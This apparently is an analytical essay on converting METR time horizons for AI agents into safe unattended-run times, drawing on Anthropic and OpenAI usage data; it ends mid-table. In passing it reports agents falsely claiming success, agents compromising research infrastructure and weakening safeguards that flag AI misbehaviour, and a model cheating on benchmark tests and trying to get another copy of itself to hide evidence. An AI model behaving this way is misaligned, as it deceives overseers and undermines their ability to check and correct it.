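This third kind of failure seems to be far more common than stopping. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models on tasks that sometimes included hazards, such as faults in the apps the models used. The agents abandoned between 0.2% and 0.5% of runs, but falsely claimed success in 27% of runs without added hazards and 61% of runs with several hazards at once. Fewer than 1% of runs reached the 70-step limit, so few agents can have stalled until the limit ended the run. These runs were short,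 but an agent that wrongly reports a short job as finished is unlikely to ask for help in a long one.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tried to detect automatically when an agent loses track of its task. It flagged a "meltdown" when the agent's choice of tools over its last few steps suddenly became much more varied. By this measure, up to 19% of runs by the strongest of the ten open models tested melted down. The paper attributes this high rate to the ambitious strategies that these models attempt. The measure would probably miss an agent that repeats the same call over and over, because its choice of tools doesn't vary. It would also miss one that works methodically from a false premise.

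### What slows the decay

Performance decays little on some kinds of work. Khanal and colleagues compared tasks that take a person under five minutes with tasks that take over two hours, giving partial credit for unfinished ones. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

When later steps depend on earlier ones, the obvious protection is to divide the work into stages and test each one before starting the next. If a job has a 50% chance of success and consists of four equal stages, each stage has an 84% chance. With a perfect test after every stage and one fresh attempt at any stage that fails, each stage's chance of success rises to 97% and the whole job's rises to 90%.

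That calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If a retry succeeds only 17% of the time, as in the earlier example based on GPT-5's results, the chance of completing the whole job rises only to 57%. The tests are still valuable, because they make the agent stop with its earlier stages intact instead of carrying on after a failure.

One of Zhao's experiments gives direct evidence that restarting from a checked result helps. Qwen3-8B received the second half of a 48-step problem as a new problem, together with the correct result of the first half. Its failure rate per block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as on a 24-step problem. The restart removed the model's earlier reasoning and also shortened the lists of numbers, so one can't tell which change helped. In practice, someone or something also has to supply a correct intermediate result.

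Starting with a fresh context can help even without a check, but it can also hurt performance. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the history, models without thinking were less affected by their past mistakes. But when Mittal shortened the history and passed the current state forward, success fell faster with each doubling of the number of steps than it did with the full history. The models in Sinha's task needed to remember only the running total. In a more complicated job, a summary may leave out something the agent needs or preserve an error as fact.

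Many scaffolds face this problem because they use compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary when the model's context fills up. Mittal's result is a reason not to shorten the history just to save money. It doesn't show that a good summary would be harmful, since the study covered only one way of shortening the context and mostly weak models.

Giving agents a separate memory has had disappointing results so far. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models with and without a scaffold that let them store notes about earlier steps. On the longest tasks, the notes either made no difference or lowered the score for every model. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote detailed daily summaries and never reread them, although writing them may have helped it think.

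An agent may also correct a mistake without learning from it. On day 163 in AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units in all. The simulator rejected the orders, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it placed the same four impossible orders and then made the same correction. The mistake recurred even though the agent had a notebook that survived compaction. Without the simulator's rejection, the agent might not have noticed the mistake.

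Asking a model to check itself is a weaker safeguard than an outside test. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their answers at each turn, but this did not fully remove self-conditioning. Mittal recommends automatic checks after individual steps, arguing that a monitor that waits for the final result can't catch a run while it is failing. This is plausible given how early the first errors occurred, but the study did not test it.

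Another option is to have ordinary software do the repetitive parts of a job. The fixed rules that outperformed four of the five models in AutoVend were also more consistent, with final results that varied by about 1% across three versions of the simulation, while the models' results varied by 11% to 46% between runs of the same version. An agent could write rules like these early in a run and then run them as a program, which would give it fewer chances to forget them. Shi and colleagues leave controlled tests of lasting changes to an agent's policy to future work.

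## From a time horizon to an unattended run: the conversion and the records of real use

Anyone can turn a time horizon into a number of minutes to leave an agent alone, as long as they accept several assumptions. The user first chooses the chance of success that the job needs, for instance with the break-even rule. They then work out how much human task time the agent can cover with that chance, and divide by the agent's speed relative to a person's. If the agent has a constant hazard, as in Ord's half-life model, the calculation is

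unattended time = (h50 / s) · ln(p)/ln(0.5)

Here h50 is the 50% horizon, p is the required chance of success, and s is the agent's speed as a multiple of a person's. An agent with an 8-hour horizon that works four times as fast as a person gives these results:

| Required chance of success | Human task time the agent can cover | Unattended time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 h | 2 h |
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 39 min |
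| 95% | 36 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 7 min | under 2 min |

A person who sees an eight-hour time horizon and leaves this agent alone for eight hours gives it time to do 32 hours of human work. The agent has a 6% chance of getting all of a job that long right.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Ord has withdrawn the constant-hazard assumption, and METR's data fit a flatter curve better. A constant hazard is still the simplest basis for this calculation, because a horizon curve describes only whole tasks, while someone who checks on a long job every 39 minutes wants to know whether the work since the last check is sound. With a constant hazard, the chance that those 39 minutes of work are sound equals the chance of completing a separate 39-minute task.

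But this assumption is generous at high success rates. With the slope of METR's fitted curve for GPT-5, the 39 minutes would shrink to 21 and the 9 minutes to about 3. With the slope for Claude Opus 4.6, they would shrink to 12 and about 1.

The speed is also a guess, since METR gives no exact figure and an agent that has lost its way may take much longer than one that succeeds. Speed can also change when ability does not. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as quickly as the regular mode. If the whole run sped up that much, the 39 minutes would become 15, but the agent would do the same amount of work and be just as likely to get it right. The amount of work the agent does limits how long the user can be away, and elapsed time is only a proxy for that work.

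Thomas Kwa writes in his notes for METR that the margin of error in the horizon itself has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. Even a factor of two means the 39-minute figure could be anywhere from 19 to 77 minutes.

Kwa addresses a related question, how much an agent speeds up research. He says a proper conversion would require measuring how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. The data could come from screen recordings or coding tool logs. Estimating unattended time would require similar records that also include when each run went wrong.

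Finally, the calculation treats the job as a single chain of work in which any mistake spoils the result. Two kinds of job show how much this assumption affects the estimate.

### Watching a training run

Suppose an agent monitors the training of a new model for ten hours. Every ten minutes it reads a few numbers and decides whether anything looks wrong. A person doing this would be on duty for ten hours but would work for only about a minute at a time. The agent can't finish early, since the training takes ten hours whoever is watching, so dividing by the agent's speed makes no sense.

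An agent might monitor a system for ten hours by making a one-minute check every ten minutes. If this counts as a ten-hour task, an agent with an 8-hour horizon has a 42% chance of success. If only the 60 minutes of checking count, the chance is 92%. Even an agent with a 15-minute horizon might do well, because it has a 95% chance of getting each check right and a problem it misses will usually still be there ten minutes later. If its errors at successive checks are independent, it will miss the same problem twice in a row about once in 500 times.

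OpenAI's experience roughly fits this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the 79% success rate for monitoring training runs covers August 1 to October 18 and counts only work done without human intervention.

Anthropic's customers already leave agents alone with monitoring work. The company had Claude score almost a million tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks of computer systems' health averaged 8.0 and watching an inbox for urgent business messages averaged 7.5, both among the highest of any use.

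What the agent may do when it sees a problem matters a great deal. If one check in a hundred leads it to stop a healthy training run, it has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in ten hours. A false alarm does much less harm if the agent can only send a message. If the agent also has to repair what it finds, the job is no longer a series of one-minute checks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The time horizon is relevant to such a repair because each step depends on the one before.

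### A thousand separate problems

METR's example of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a harder case for the formula. At four times human speed, the agent spends 15 minutes on each problem and runs for 250 hours, more than ten days. If the problems are counted as one 1,000-hour task, the predicted chance of success is effectively zero.

But the agent has a 92% chance on each problem, so it should get about 917 of them right. It does as well on the tenth day as on the first, so its neglect curve is flat. A user who accepts 90% accuracy can stay away for all ten days, but a user who needs 95% can't rely on its unchecked answers for even an hour. An agent with a one-hour horizon would run for just as long and get about half the problems right.

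The problems have to be independent in practice. If the agent works through them in one long conversation, early errors may lead to later ones, so it is safer to start each problem with a fresh context. A misread instruction, such as one about the answer format, could spoil all 1,000 answers, but the user would probably notice this by checking the first 20 before leaving.

The sensible input to the formula is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. That is about a minute for watching the training run and an hour for the mathematics problems, and it may be the entire job for debugging a complex system. A user cannot infer this length from the elapsed time or the total amount of work, and may not know it until the job is under way.

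### Questions and damage

An agent may also stop long before it makes a mistake. Anthropic found that 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent is therefore most likely to stop on the jobs where leaving it unattended for a long time would be most useful.

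Suppose the agent in the first example asks a question every 30 minutes on average, at random times. It then has a 27% chance of working for 39 minutes without asking one. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that its work is sound gives a 22% chance that the user comes back after 39 minutes to find sound work and no time lost.

The user can reduce the number of questions an agent asks by settling likely choices in advance and granting wider permissions, but wider permissions increase the damage the agent can do. One bad action in a company can cost far more than the job is worth, whereas the worst possible result in a METR test is a score of zero.

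OpenAI had such a case in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The lost training was probably worth more than any task those agents were working on. According to EconoTimes, the company disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

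The conversion can't account for this because it estimates only when the job will go wrong, and an agent can do harm in the first minute or during a run that completes its task perfectly. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated across its customers, an agent would take an average of two irreversible actions in a run of 250. Many agents can't take any, and others presumably take far more. Checking on the agent sooner reduces the number of such actions, but only limiting what it can access caps the damage any one of them can do.

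### How long Claude Code works at a stretch

Records of real use offer a check on this conversion, but no company has published both how long its agents run and how often the long runs succeed. Anthropic has published run lengths, and OpenAI has published success rates.

Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the fall may have come from the number of users doubling between January and mid-February, or from people returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

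At the time, the longest horizon METR had published was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If that model works four times as fast as a person, the formula gives 72 minutes of unattended time at 50% success and 23 minutes at 80%. Claude Code's longest turns fall between those two times. The formula gives a 67% chance of success at 42 minutes and over 99% at the median turn length of 45 seconds.

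That is weaker confirmation than it looks. A 45-second turn usually shows only that someone asked for work that took 45 seconds. Nobody scored the 42-minute turns, and an unknown number of users watched them from start to finish.

The long turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out. If users had been leaving agents alone for as long as the models could manage, each better model should have produced a jump. Anthropic concludes that the length of a run also depends on factors such as users' growing trust, their ambition and improvements to the product. It calls the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

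Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The combination is promising because fewer interventions alone could just mean that users were less careful. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and 3.3 interventions per session is still far from unattended work.

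By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic weights this share by how long the work would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure shows a large shift in who does the work, but it includes supervised work.

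### How often OpenAI's agents succeed alone

In September 2026, OpenAI reported on the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. An AI agent automatically judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would take and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates rose in several groups. But in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group had involved at least one human intervention.

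Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding about tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours", making the common mistake of confusing human task time with agent run time. At four times human speed, an agent would spend one to two hours on one of these tasks.

OpenAI's November report gave the share of delegated tasks that agents completed with no intervention at all. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI both relay the main figures:

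| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The two reports used different methods, so combining them gives only a rough idea of how much human help adds. If at least half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in March also needed an intervention, agents with help available succeeded at 26% or more of all tasks of that length, at least twice the 13% they managed alone.

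The November figures can also be used to test the constant hazard on real work. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success. The agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks in October, so the formula predicts 21% on the longer ones, but they succeeded on 35%. For March it predicts 5%, and they succeeded on 13%. Success declines more slowly with length than the formula predicts, as it does in METR's tests, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could again be the reason.

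Agents at OpenAI run without much attention. The Rundown AI reports that they run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday watching agents could give each hour of agent work at most ten and a half minutes. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Running time measures activity, though, and the 46 hours include work that failed.

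### The same months on METR's chart

In March 2026, the longest published horizon was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's curve for that model predicts about 70% success on a task of just under three hours and 61% on a task of just under six hours. Those lengths are roughly in the middle of OpenAI's two groups, where OpenAI's agents had success rates of 23% and 13%.

OpenAI's researchers presumably used their own company's models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. METR's measurement of the horizon was also very uncertain, but not enough to explain the gap. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of the 95% interval that Cotra reported, predicts 59% and 49% with the same slope.

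October is harder to compare because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. Naam instead estimated horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. His ratios of 133 and 177 compare work inside OpenAI and Google with the best model anywhere. When he matched the models, the ratios at 80% success fell to 33 and 41, which are about a quarter of the size but still very large.

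One can also fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's November figures, if the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range. The results are rough, because two points determine the curve exactly and leave nothing to check it against:

| Estimated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% figures are far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. But they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies for September, and Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. This evidence suggests that agents became much more likely to complete long jobs alone but hardly more reliable on short ones. An agent working at four times human speed would finish 16 minutes of human work in four minutes, so the user could be away for only that long.

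### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap comes from which tasks people include. Success at OpenAI ranged from 25% on code for running finished models to 79% on monitoring, so an average depends heavily on the mix. If these were the only two kinds of work and monitoring made up a fifth of it, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If monitoring made up two-fifths, the same agents would succeed 47% of the time. METR's average depends on its own mix, and there is no reason to expect the two mixes to match.

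Familiarity with the code could account for even more of the gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. OpenAI describes its measure as the estimated time a human would take, which could mean a researcher who already knows the project. If it does, and a similar ratio applies, a 2–4 hour task at OpenAI would be a 10–72 hour task on METR's scale. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts between 25% and 53% success on tasks that long, and OpenAI's agents succeeded 23% of the time. Most of the gap in March might then come from the difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. This is only a possibility, because the ratio comes from a few tasks and the upper part of the 10–72 hour range is beyond anything METR had measured.

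METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR uses a program to check the result of each task. OpenAI's classifier looks for evidence of what happened, and a researcher's rejection of clumsy code may well count as evidence of failure even if the code passes its tests. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. METR's tests capture these problems only if they affect the score.

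Real research tasks also often take more time and money to attempt. On a typical benchmark task, an agent can run a test, see it fail and try again within minutes. In a research company, testing an idea may occupy expensive processors for hours, so the agent gets fewer chances to correct itself. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, and that for the heaviest-using tenth of researchers the figure was at least $23,000. Such costs give people a reason to stop an agent early if it seems to be on the wrong track, and the task then no longer counts as a success without intervention.

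Anthropic's records seem to show that people supervise agents more than they need to, while OpenAI's show agents failing at more than half of the longer jobs they attempt alone. Both can be true, since a user may watch a 45-second edit that needed no supervision and then hand over a six-hour task that was too hard for the agent. People probably do supervise short, routine work more than they need to, but OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt that this extends to work that takes a person several hours.

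### Who chose the work, and who stepped in

Neither company assigned tasks at random. As people learn which jobs an agent does well, they can delegate more of those and fewer of the others. OpenAI acknowledged that this might explain part of the rise from March to October. But OpenAI's September report also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before, which would lower the success rate even if the agents were improving. Sorting tasks by length removes some of the effect of these shifts, but tasks of the same length can still become easier or harder over time.

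OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. Many of these are likely hard to check, such as deciding which experiment to run next. The success rates therefore apply best to work with a clear result and may overstate success on the rest.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of how many were needed. Of the Claude Code interruptions that Anthropic sorted, 7% were by people who wanted to do the next step themselves, and another 5% were by people who wanted to change their request. Neither reason means that the agent had failed. Other interruptions may have corrected mistakes that the agent would have fixed itself. Counting all these interventions makes agents look less capable of working alone than they are.

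Errors occur in the other direction too, because a failed run may count as an unaided success if nobody looks closely at the result. On Anthropic's public platform, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The complex tasks can't have needed less help. Anthropic suggests people were less involved because approving every action becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks tend to come from experienced users, who grant more freedom.

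Even determining whether a human was involved is difficult. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was almost always right when it labeled a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. If OpenAI's classifier made a similar error, it would miss some unaided successes, but it could just as easily have made errors that favor the agents.

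To avoid these problems, a company would need an experiment like Crandall's, in which a computer locked people out of their robots. The company would assign ordinary jobs to agents, prevent anyone from intervening for a randomly chosen period, and then have someone inspect the work.

### Whether horizons rank agents correctly

Comparing two agents' time horizons might still show which is better left unattended, even if neither horizon indicates for how long. The difference between two models' horizons is a little more certain than either horizon, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models and an unusually difficult set of tasks lowers both horizons together. Even so, Kwa writes in his notes for METR that he sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

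Large differences in task horizon probably carry over to unattended work. From March to October, as new models replaced old ones, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other, which fits that view. But OpenAI's figures combine all the models in use each month, and its researchers were also getting better at using them. Neither company has published unaided success rates for several named models on the same kind of work, so the ranking of models by horizon remains untested there.

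A ranking of models by time horizon could be wrong for a particular user. METR's curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 cross, so the order of two models can depend on the success rate the job requires. It can also depend on the kind of work, since a model that is better at writing difficult code isn't necessarily better at watching a training run.

Speed can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one has an 8-hour horizon and works eight times as fast as a person, while the other has a 6-hour horizon and works three times as fast. At 50% success, the formula gives the first agent one hour unattended and the second two hours. The first is the better choice for someone who wants a job finished, because it does more work before it is likely to fail. The second suits someone who has to attend a two-hour meeting and wants the agent to still be running properly at the end.

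METR's tests also don't measure how an agent behaves toward an absent user. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Asking can shorten an unattended run and improve its result, but it earns no credit on a test where nobody answers. More capable agents may also be able to do more damage. In August, OpenAI moved work with its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. A model like that would rank near the top by horizon, but a company might have good reason to choose another agent to leave running overnight with access to its network.

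## How quickly the estimates go out of date

Each time-horizon estimate applies to one model, and developers replace their models every few months. METR reports how fast horizons are growing as a doubling time, the calendar time in which the best models' horizon doubles. To calculate it, METR plots the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, with a steeper line meaning a shorter doubling time.

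METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. METR compared exponential growth with linear growth and with a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. Exponential growth fit much better than either for models released up to March 2025. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

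### Doubling times and old figures

METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen twice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of Kwa and colleagues' original paper, gives the seven-month figure. The latest estimate, from Kinniment and colleagues, has a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

| Published | Doubling time | Basis | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
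|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | about 4.3 months | Models since 2023, larger task set | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | Update with much longer tasks | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The first two rows differ partly because they cover different years. With the very short tasks left out, the 2025 paper found growth about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole period. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Anyone who quoted a seven-month doubling time in 2026 was therefore using an average that included several slower years.

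If the doubling time is d months, the best models' horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a figure for the best model is too low by a factor of about 3 after six months and 10 after a year. Across the interval for the doubling time, the one-year factor ranges from about 5 to 50. Someone who knows only that the best horizon was five hours a year ago can conclude that it is now between 27 and 260 hours.

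These factors apply to the best model available, which may not be the one in use. The published figure in the billing example was five months old. If the programmer's agent still runs on the model METR measured, its horizon hasn't grown. If the agent's maker has since switched to the newest model, the figure is probably too low by a factor of about 2.6. So the user has to know which model the agent runs on as well as how old the figure is.

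The doubling time can go out of date too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This is its main conclusion as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A line fitted through several years of models averages over a recent change like this and so lags behind it.

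If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 4.3 months would fall to just over two months, near the fast end of Kinniment and colleagues' interval. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

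On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but her forecast was higher because growth might have sped up.

Cotra gave up the forecast on March 5, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about twelve hours. No model had reached 24 hours, but Opus 4.6 was halfway there with ten months of the year left. Ten months of growth from twelve hours would give 32 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, 60 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months, and 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6. Cotra looked at the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that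 the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

That guess may well prove right. Naam cites an estimate that the 80% horizon had reached 26.7 hours by September 1, and 50% horizons have usually been about five times as long.

A shorter doubling time also brings forward the dates projected from the older trend. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected models to manage a 40-hour week's work in 2027 and a month's work in 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, models would reach those levels in August 2026 and March 2027.

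Some expectations have been too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The gap is much larger for real work. The 80% horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long as Naam's estimates for work inside OpenAI and Google.

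Extrapolating far beyond 100 hours raises a different problem. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month-long project fairly well but can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test. Most very long projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing others.

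Cotra thinks dividing long projects into smaller tasks for agents probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it worked even in part, a project's length would be a poor measure of how hard it is for agents. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

### Running out of hard tasks

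METR can only locate a model's horizon if the model fails enough of the long tasks. Lee compares this limitation with that of MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR's measure has no maximum score, so when models solve the hardest tasks, the upper end of the margin of error rises sharply instead.

A single task can then shift the estimate by hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Alexander Barry's note for METR shows that removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers the model's horizon from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

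In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the January 2026 tasks. At the current pace, the best horizon would have grown from 12 to 16 hours in about six weeks.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Four attempts would cost $32,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

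The 80% horizon, which is more useful to someone leaving an agent alone, should take longer to exceed the range the tasks can measure. If it is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it will reach 16 hours about eight months after the 50% horizon does.

### Corrections and cheating

A published figure can also change when the model and the tasks stay the same. On February 20, 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it removed the mistaken penalty on steep curves, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. According to Barry's note, the penalty had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. It must therefore have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

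Cheating has caused much larger discrepancies. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

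| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

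The first row is the most relevant to someone who leaves an agent alone, because a result obtained by cheating has to be redone. But METR believes that the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the rate could be quite different on a user's own jobs. A run that ends in a cheat also looks finished. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior, which an absent user would be unlikely to notice.

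### Late and missing measurements

METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but the software breaks or the tasks need repairs. Publication can take even longer. GPT-5.2 came out about two months before Opus 4.6, according to Lee, but METR didn't add it to the chart until February 4. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the best models' horizon grows by almost half in two months.

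METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so it skips some models. Users of those models can only guess their horizons from their predecessors or the trend. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described a chart that ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May. By the November update, the chart's last point was more than six months old, long enough for the best horizon to have more than tripled.

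### Why the trend is sturdier than any one figure

If METR's human task times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same because the ratios between horizons would not change. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If a 3.6-month doubling time changed by 10% in either direction, horizons would grow between 8 and 13 times in a year. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

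Lee's rounded figures show that the recent speed-up can also hold even if the latest estimate is much too high. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's was 40 minutes in December 2024, a doubling time of 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the doubling time was 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's real horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its 95% interval, the doubling time was 4.7 months, still shorter than the earlier 6.3 months.

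The speed-up can't come from the range between 2 and 30 minutes either, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder. The models had already passed through that range when growth accelerated. In April, Lee still thought the acceleration might be a statistical artifact, but a later estimate by Kinniment and colleagues makes that less likely.

Other tests show similar growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months.

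All of this concerns work that a computer can score. For the jobs that OpenAI's researchers delegated, the rough horizons calculated earlier imply a doubling time of about five months at 50% success, but more than a year and a half at 80%. Each estimate rests on only two points, so both could be far off. Still, a user who needs reliable results shouldn't assume that a new model can run alone ten times as long as last year's.

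### Why a neglect time ages differently

A team's estimate of neglect time can go out of date even if the model stays the same. If the company's security staff require the agent to ask before using the network, the time between interventions may fall overnight from forty minutes to five. If the team writes better automatic tests, the agent can catch more of its own mistakes, and the neglect time rises.

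People also give better agents harder work. Suppose an agent repairing small bugs goes wrong once every 100 minutes on average. A new model halves that rate, so the team starts giving it redesigns, which go wrong twice as often as repairs. The agent again fails once every 100 minutes. The team is getting more valuable work done, but anyone who looked only at the time between failures would conclude that the new model was no improvement. A similar shift may partly explain why Claude Code's median turn stayed at about 45 seconds for months while the models improved.

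A team that measured a neglect time of 25 minutes last year can't estimate its current neglect time by multiplying that figure by the growth in METR's horizons. The old figure may not be a safe minimum either, since a change in the code or the permissions may have shortened the neglect time.

### How a team can keep its own estimate current

The team first needs a log of its runs. For each run, the team should record the kind of job, the model, the scaffold and its permissions, whether anyone was watching, and the minute and reason for every intervention, with questions kept separate from corrections. When a review finds a mistake, someone should trace it back to the minute the work first went wrong, because the user may have noticed it much later.

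A run counts as a censored observation if it ends with sound work and no intervention, or if a user checks it and finds it in order. Finished runs need a proper review before they count, because otherwise undiscovered mistakes will be logged as successes.

The team should also vary when people check on the agent, ideally by drawing the time at random before each run, as in Crandall's robot experiments. If everyone checks after 30 minutes, the log will have no data on what happens when an agent is left alone for longer. The experiment should exclude jobs that could do irreversible damage.

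Suppose a team logs ten unattended runs on similar jobs, with check-in times of 20, 45 or 90 minutes. Three runs finish with sound work, after 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Three others are still sound at their check-ins, at 20, 45 and 90 minutes. One agent stops at minute 12 to ask a question, and reviewers trace mistakes in the other three runs to minutes 25, 40 and 70.

| Minute | Problem | Runs still under observation | Estimated share without a problem |
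|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Question | 10 | 90% |
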